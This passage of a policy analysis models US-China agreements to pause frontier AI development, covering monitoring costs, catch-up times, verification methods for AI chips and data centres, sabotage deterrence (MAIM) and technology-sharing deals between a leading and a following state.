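The date when cooperation ends is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the critical window is about 3.4 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, Gan's 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the critical window is nearly 14 months, which is longer than the follower needs to catch up even on the first day, so the agreement never starts. Cooperation also ends earlier if the leader is slow to restart its programme, at month 14.8 instead of 18.9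 with a one-month delay and at month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

Cutting a pause short could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent if they pause for 12 months and do safety research, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume a very pessimistic starting scenario and that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that second assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

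If the two sides stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would not shrink. But Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause, lets computing power grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, defends that choice, provided that the two sides prepare to cut computing power if the deal breaks down, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In Gan's model, this would help if it could disable the cheater's chips before the window closed, and it would have to work faster each year.

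### Closer rivals, unequal stakes and shared safety research

Gan varies the example in several ways. The table keeps the cost of monitoring at 27 and assumes that the leader can restart at once.

| Case | Follower's catch-up time at the start (months) | Critical window (months) | Month in which cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example (81% of follower's progress from diffusion) | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
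| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, follower keeps pace by itself | 6.0 | 6.89 | Never starts |
| No diffusion, follower has equal computing power | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |
| Leader would have 45% of strategic control | 12.0 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| Leader would have 60% of strategic control | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |

In the first four cases the follower is six months behind, but how it has kept up differs. A follower with strong research of its own does not slow down as it approaches the leader, which leaves less time to respond. Deterring one with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, although an agreement with it could start if monitoring cost half as much.

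If the two countries have equally good AI, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so Gan instead asks how large a secret lead would have to be to decide the contest. Cooperation never starts if six months of full-speed progress is enough. It lasts until month 12.4 if twelve months are needed, and until month 22.8 if eighteen are needed.

These results complicate the argument that a leader should sign early because its lead will fade. A leader that expects the follower to catch up has more reason to want an agreement, but an agreement between near equals is harder to enforce. By the time the leader is willing to sign, an agreement may not give either side enough warning of a breakout.

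The country with the smaller share of strategic control gains less from restraint and has more to gain by cheating. A leader might insist on keeping 70 per cent of control, which would make restraint very attractive to it. With that share, Gan's formula gives a critical window of about 16 months for the follower. The follower could catch up in 12 months, so the agreement would never start. Increasing the leader's share makes a limit more attractive to the leader but also harder to enforce.

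Safety research has the opposite effect. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors can check that they do it, a 36-month pause that both observe carries about a third less risk. Gan applies that reduction to the 10 per cent risk of catastrophe under restraint, lowering it to 6.8 per cent. Restraint is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, cheating is less tempting, and each country will pay for more monitoring. Together, these changes extend cooperation by more than six months. The gain disappears only if checking the research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

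### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges how much of this depends on assumed values, and one of his own checks shows how much they matter. The main example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in an open race, but his simulation of the same scenario gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart it is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1, but cooperation is possible only until month 10.4. If the simulated risk is 28 per cent instead, each country gains so little from restraint that cooperation fails almost immediately.

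The finding that the window shrinks as computing power grows is much more secure than any of the dates, because it assumes only that a cheater with more chips works faster.

The cost of monitoring in Gan's model looks too high if it covers only inspectors and equipment. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 that Gan assigns to developing frontier AI. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Searching for hidden data centres would cost more, but probably not hundreds of times more. If monitoring were that cheap, its cost would no longer end cooperation. Cooperation would then depend on whether inspectors could find a secret programme quickly enough, however much was spent.

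Gan's cost leaves out the damage a country might suffer from letting its rival monitor it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that verifying compliance with its proposed treaty could leak sensitive information. Leaks would also speed up diffusion. If they doubled the rate, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about eight months instead of twelve, so monitoring could reduce the warning time it was supposed to protect.

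The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that when inspectors find an anomaly, people still have to decide whether it is a mistake or a covert project. Gan allows no time for this decision, which is the second of the three tasks in the START assessment. If a government spent a month arguing about what the evidence meant, that would have the same effect as taking a month longer to restart.

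A more basic problem is that a breakout by the follower may not be worth much. Suppose, in Gan's calibration, that the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but then has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader restarts on schedule, overtakes it and finishes first, in month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 for complete strategic control therefore makes sense only if the follower can use its temporary advantage before the leader returns. With a payoff of 2.8 instead, the formula gives a critical window of about 3.3 months, and the follower would remain deterred for much longer.

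Gan's example has the opposite problem with breakouts by the leader. Gan assumes that the follower has twelve months to respond, however late in the pause the breakout comes. If the follower's response time also shrinks as the leader adds chips, and twelve months of secret full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Gan also assumes that a follower that catches the leader cheating can restart and regain its half of strategic control. This is hard to believe of a country that starts six months behind and does research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The example therefore probably overstates the danger that the follower will cheat and understates the danger that the leader will.

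Applying the model to Plan A requires another adjustment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation survives in Gan's main example. Extending his figures suggests that monitoring at half the cost would support a pause of that length for only about the first three years. In a variant with slower AI progress but similar catch-up times, after almost six years the follower needs less than three weeks to catch up.

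However, Gan assumes that the cheater can use all the computing power it would normally use for research, which Plan A is designed to prevent. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would trace 98.5 per cent of chips and open their licensed data centres to each other's auditors, although the technology for this would take one or two years to prepare. If a secret programme had only 1.5 per cent of the follower's computing power, its research would run at about 12 per cent of the normal speed under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. The catch-up time would be shorter if most of the untraced chips were in one country, and would shrink further as that country hid more of them. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

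*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. One country might expel the inspectors and openly put all its audited data centres to work. Gan's catch-up times fit that case better than they fit a covert project, because the country really would have all its chips. The other side would know immediately, so it would have the whole catch-up time to restart. Two years into the pause, that would be 5.74 months for the leader. The time needed to restart would matter far more than the quality of the inspections.

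### When nothing is paused

An arrangement that only gives warning has to work differently, because a side that hasn't stopped its programme can't respond by restarting it. In Gan's simulation of an open race, a leader at full speed is always at least 9.9 months of catch-up time ahead. It therefore doesn't need to watch the follower to stay in front, although it could learn from observation how long it might safely stop.

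A leader that used this information to slow down on its own would have to time the slowdown carefully. In Gan's simulations, a rule that capped the leader's monthly risk raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slowed the leader late, when AI was most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period worked better. When the leader devoted 5 per cent of its computing power to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the risk fell to 41 per cent, but the leader's catch-up time also fell, to as little as 4.5 months.

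A follower that is already developing AI as fast as it can can use a warning only to negotiate, protect its nuclear forces or interfere with the leader's programme. It must act before the leader's advantage becomes too large to answer. In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of machine learning systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the first half of this advance takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

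A warning based on how capable the leader's AI has become would therefore arrive late. The follower would have three months if the leader had to report when it was halfway, and 18 months if it had to report as soon as AI could automate machine learning engineering. According to Gan's equations, the leader would be only about two-fifths of the way there four months before the end, so a follower might reasonably conclude that it still had plenty of time.

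How fast AI improves matters much more here than during a pause. Doubling the 18 months to 36 barely changes when cooperation ends in Gan's agreement, but it doubles the longest warning a follower could get from observation alone. The AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Observation can't lengthen that time, just as inspectors alone could not have given Iran's neighbours a year's warning. If the leader accepts no limits, the follower needs a response it can complete in the time the leader's progress leaves. Protecting nuclear forces could easily take longer than 18 months, so the follower has reason to ask for notice at the very beginning, when the leader's work still looks modest and the leader has the most to lose from interference.

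## What monitoring reveals and why either side may fear it

The follower would learn from early notice that the leader's programme was about to accelerate, and perhaps also where the work was happening and how to interfere with it. Other kinds of monitoring have the same side effect, because an inspector who checks one fact usually learns others. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

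The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Two rivals could in principle save the money they spend on an arms race by agreeing to whatever outcome it would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. This doesn't explain why a state would refuse to let its rival look wherever it likes, which would prove that it is complying.

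### Two requirements that can conflict

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and a rival observes it. The observed state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors. An agreement with inspectors must meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that secret arming must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the observer detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal, W is what the observed state would get once armed, P is what it would get if caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. As in Powell's condition, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period. The left-hand side is the most a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is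 what it can expect to gain.

The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that the observer would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal:

1 + δE + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

E is what the observer could get from a conflict by using what its inspectors learned, and N is what the observed state gets without a deal. The right-hand side is the total value the two states are dividing. The deal has to be worth more than the observer's option of exploiting the inspections and the observed state's option of expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

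An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Let δ be 0.9, which makes the total value 10. Without a deal, conflict leaves the observer with 5 and the observed state with 3. Arming lowers the observed state's payoff by 0.2 and has a 30 per cent chance of success each period. Success would give that state 8. Suppose also that inspections shift value in a conflict from the observed state to the observer, in proportion to how reliably they detect cheating.

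| Value shifted if detection were certain | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance of detection that is safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 62% | 72% | Yes |
| 2 | 85% | 36% | No |

As the side effects of inspection grow, inspectors have to stop sooner. They also have to detect more, because an observer in a stronger position will concede less, so the observed state has less to lose by cheating.

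Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspections have no side effects, even if the observed state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. They assume that inspectors cost almost nothing compared with arming, whereas monitoring is expensive in Gan's game. They also treat arms only as a way to get a larger share of a fixed total. But AI also creates wealth, so a leader that accepted a limit would give up wealth as well as bargaining power, and it might not sign even if inspection were perfect.

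### How the trade-off has blocked agreements

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s succeeded without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries kept to the limits. Air and land forces were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let an army expand quickly. Checking limits on them would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Its First Lord feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

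Weapons inspections could endanger Iraq's government as well as embarrass it. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

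The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on monitoring, despite fears about what it would reveal, in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed intrusive inspection of a single production facility, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

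The rivalries in these cases, together with the rest of the Cold War arms race, account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused. The missile treaty is the most persuasive case because the same two rivals failed with one method of inspection and succeeded with another, although the Soviet leadership had also changed in between.

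### What each side would expose

AI inspections would put different secrets at risk in the two countries.

| What inspectors examine | What a leader could lose | What a follower could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and research plans | Algorithms that the follower has not discovered | Evidence of how much it copies |
| Stored models | Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use at once | Proof that its best model is weaker than its rival thought |
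| Tests of unreleased models | The true size of its lead | The true size of its lag |
| Chip registers | The amount and location of its computing power | Which chips it obtained despite export controls |
| Data-centre sites | Details of power and networks that would help a saboteur | The same details, with fewer other sites to fall back on |

If each country's inspectors read the other's training code, leaks would help the follower more than the leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a follower eight months behind that learned all the leader's methods could do the same training with about half the chips it would otherwise need, while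 the leader would mostly learn things it already knew.

A chip register would probably hurt the follower more than the leader. Serial numbers could help American officials trace chips that had reached China illegally and close the smuggling routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on exported chips that could later help verify an international agreement. Beijing could reasonably suspect that American officials would also use information from the agreement to enforce export controls.

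Revealing the true gap could hurt the leader as well as the follower. If the leader's unreleased models were little better than its public ones, the leader would be in Britain's position, and its allies and rivals would learn that it was weaker than they had believed.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm an open society less than a closed one, because journalists already report much of what inspectors would see, and civilian firms own many of the sites. This is only partly true of American AI, because the largest data centres are public knowledge but the most valuable secrets belong to the civilian firms. Chinese officials might worry more about what inspectors would learn about the state itself.

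States can share some information with little risk. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, frontier companies in both countries probably already understand industry-level technical measures, so publishing these would hardly affect the balance between them. Monitoring limited to industry totals would be fairly safe, but it would not show what any particular laboratory was doing.

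### Why software is harder to see than chips

Like battleships, the largest data centres are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies can find them from their buildings and power use, so two states could agree to limit how many they build and check compliance without admitting inspectors. But nobody can tell reliably from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

Algorithms leave far less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. Scher considers clusters that small "effectively undetectable".

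A secret team would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually need more chips. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. He guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. That might be right for companies and academics, but a ban would not deter people working secretly for the government that was supposed to enforce it.

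AI that does research would make scarce skills less of an obstacle, because a state could copy its AI researchers instead of recruiting people. Its rival would also have fewer people to question or turn into informants. Scher sees one advantage for monitoring, since close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

Better algorithms also undermine limits on chips. The MIRI draft would require states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same assurance. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer, which underlies today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

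### Showing compliance while disclosing less

Like the missile sensor, the ideal method would provide the answer to one question and no other information. Self-reporting discloses very little, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that it does not replace external oversight. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the methods vary in maturity.

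Inspection, auditing and other forms of oversight are the most mature ways to monitor AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors can count chips, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need those tools or access to the code, records and staff that hold the most valuable secrets.

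Proof-based methods could avoid some of that exposure. As Lawfare explains, one state can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. The program might report only whether a training run stayed below a limit. Some recent Nvidia chips already support a version of this, called confidential computing, for less sensitive work on a limited scale. But Scher and Thiergart warn in a 2024 MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

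Infrastructure-based methods use equipment in or around the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. The record is raw evidence that someone must then compare with the operator's account of what the cluster was doing.

Restricting the connections between chips comes closer to the missile sensor. For example, groups of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within each group but slowly between groups. The groups could still answer written questions efficiently but could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think the restriction would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although new training methods that needed less communication would weaken it.

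*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods into six largely independent layers to check compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | How it would show compliance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
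| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Checking the work probably requires separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
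| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For now, the six layers are much less redundant than they appear. A government that can keep its staff silent defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews, which leaves its rival dependent on espionage.

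Estimates of how long better methods will take are fairly hopeful. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one monitoring device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they expect most methods to need years of research. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and places to test the equipment.

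Joint development might help, since neither country is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology until that technology is ready. This makes an early agreement possible but worsens the trade-off, because states would have to admit people where a sensor might later be enough.

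The alternative is to switch the chips off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training today would probably require this, with inspectors and satellites checking that data centres stayed shut. An idle data centre reveals little about algorithms, but its owner loses all the services it provided. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the wars, when the great powers could have banned both military and civilian vehicles to avoid having to tell them apart.

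### The access that strict limits would need

MIRI's draft agreement would let many data centres keep running in return for extensive access. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to provide all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

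Within 120 days, each country would also register the location, number and connections of the chips in its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Data centres would have continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors could interview researchers, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations.

The draft protects secrets by barring inspectors from removing data from a training site and by allowing less intrusive checks at military data centres. The military exception is sensible, but a state could use it to hide violations. The 2015 Iran deal involved a similar compromise. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear sites but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

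Other provisions weaken the protections. The agreement's technical body could request copies of models from monitored training runs, and would have to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. A literal reading of that requirement could include the models themselves. The loss would be limited, because permitted runs would be far smaller than today's frontier runs. Older, larger models would be more valuable to a thief, and companies could keep running them in data centres that foreign inspectors visited.

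The provision for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, gives up transparency instead. Each country could face up to 20 a year and would have to grant access within 24 hours. But every inspection would need unanimous approval from a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no such veto, though Scher notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection under it.

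The draft admits that the agreement would give up the American lead, but argues that this would be better than a race to superintelligence.

### What would stay hidden

Even with this much access, inspectors could miss a large amount of computing power. According to the draft, data centres with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find, and those with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. It leaves open how hard it would be to find those with 1,000, and predicts that clusters below 100 would be quite difficult to find.

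They estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. That cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in a little over three years. Several hidden clusters could work together and finish sooner if methods for training across distant sites kept improving.

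A few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to search for an alternative to current AI methods. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could miss such a project. If it succeeded, chip counts would no longer show how close a country was to a breakout.

Forbidden research could also take place inside an approved data centre. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, and it acknowledges that monitoring what those models do is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. It was written in 2025 in the belief that existing models could not contribute much to superintelligence research. But by late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many of the research tasks the company gave them. An inspector could correctly confirm that a data centre was only running an existing model without knowing that the model was designing its successor.

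## Threats and payments that can change a refusal

A leader that refuses inspectors still risks spying, and perhaps sabotage, by its rival. In terms of the refusal threshold, a threat of sabotage lowers the leader's chance of winning, while a payment can make restraint worth more to whichever side is refusing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone signs a treaty. A superintelligence project threatens other states whether its builder keeps control of the system or loses it. States therefore spy on each other, and if one makes a bid for dominance, the others disable its project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, none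 makes the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike:

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 to justify a strike when π is 50 per cent, and 910 when π is 10 per cent. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race would have no second strike, so the threat of retaliation couldn't protect it.

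A follower therefore has to act before the leader succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and describe MAIM as pre-emption. MAIM doesn't need retaliation, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project can be enough to deter a state.

A leader that put its chance of a durable lead at 70 per cent would refuse a verified limit, because that is above the earlier refusal threshold of 53 per cent. If it thought sabotage had a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, its estimate would fall to 49 per cent and it would sign. It would sign if it put the chance of successful sabotage anywhere above about 24 per cent.

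A threat of sabotage can win the leader's agreement only if the terms offer it something better than a wrecked programme. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that halting AI development is about as bad for a state as suffering an attack, so it may as well risk the attack. The refusal rule supports them when restraint is worth no more than a failed race. The threshold is then zero, and the leader refuses however likely sabotage is to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the leader down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. That may be true, but slowing the leader down does not get it to accept monitoring. A follower that wants an agreement needs to combine its threat with acceptable terms.

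### What the threat depends on

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Probability | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and many influential people there doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
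| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in hardened or scattered data centres |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent, barely more than the 24 per cent that would change the leader's mind in the example. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and an attack that delayed the leader by six months might still leave it ahead. On these numbers, an American government that was fairly confident of winning could reasonably accept or refuse monitoring.

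Much of the doubt about the second claim concerns the red line, the point at which a state would attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the standard conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM does not yet meet them. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts AI development with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for normal activity. A leader in AI could enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

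Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious once it happens, whereas the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual and take place inside a company.

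The threat also works only while the leader's programme is vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is vulnerable now, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax and few firms can supply the best chips. A leader could try to reduce these vulnerabilities instead of accepting monitoring. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

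In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that even a threat of missile strikes would be credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to protect and disperse their own. Protecting and dispersing them contradicts the advice of MAIM's supporters, who want states to avoid hardening that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

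### Can fear of a mistaken attack favour monitoring?

A government relying on spies might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) illustrates the first mistake with a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. The second mistake could happen if progress came from better algorithms, which satellites can't see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.

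The essay adds that intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that a breakthrough could come faster than they can interpret their evidence. Spying can also raise tension, because the same operation could be used to steal a model or to check on it. A state that mistakenly thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the spies are good. Suppose one in twenty sudden expansions of a leader's computing power is part of a bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless expansions. Out of 1,000 expansions, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless expansions, so about two alarms in three would be false. If inspectors cut the error rate for harmless expansions to 1 per cent, fewer than one alarm in five would be false.

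Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage could lead to verification, since states won't rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason. The first reply is only partly convincing. Rivals might attack by mistake without any doctrine, but a doctrine under which armed forces prepare and signal such attacks could make mistakes more frequent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

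The second reply is stronger, at least for a leader that isn't seeking dominance. Such a leader is safer if its rival can see what it is doing, so it has its own reason to accept monitoring. A leader that is seeking dominance has reason to refuse, because inspectors would confirm its rival's suspicions. Fear of a mistaken attack is therefore most likely to persuade a leader that already expects its lead to fade or has decided not to exploit it.

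A leader of that kind still has to show that it won't change its mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats reassurance as protection for the leader, because it lowers the risk of a preventive war. It gives two reasons why a promise made before a state becomes dominant may not be believable afterwards. First, consequences that would hurt the state today may be trivial once it is dominant. Second, different people may be in charge by then, or the same people may want different things.

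A leading state can't prove it is peaceful by making a sacrifice in advance. An aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding attack while it finishes its work. The leader could instead place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, but that loss might seem small compared with world dominance.

But the follower may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that dominance is possible, and if it expects to catch up within a few years, it only has to trust the leader until then. Observation could be enough in that case, because it shows that the leader isn't trying to gain dominance now.

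This motive is probably weak for now. Mazarr finds that most reports say Chinese experts see AI competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If the American government does not expect an attack, it has little reason to make concessions to prevent one.

### Paying with technology

A leader may also want something from the follower, such as an end to research that could cause accidents or put the follower ahead. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which the follower stops its research and the leader shares older discoveries in return.

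In each period, a state that does research pays a cost and may make a discovery. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and any new one at the frontier might be transformative AI, which would end the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, they go back to racing.

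In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery. It also causes each state an expected 0.25 in accident losses. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the two states split if both have it. A new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, which gives the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4. The discount factor is 0.95. Stafford and Trager report which side would break the deal at each size of gap between the two states, and solving their model for this case gives the values behind those choices.

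| Gap, in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Value to follower: deal or race | Value to leader after a discovery: share or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | Follower refuses |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | Both accept |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | Leader refuses |

The deal is worth the same at every gap because it holds the gap constant. A follower one discovery behind refuses it because the follower still has a good chance of winning the race. A leader three discoveries ahead has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries than make the deal. Both sides accept only at a gap of two, where the follower's chance of winning is low enough for it to stop racing but high enough for the leader to want a deal.

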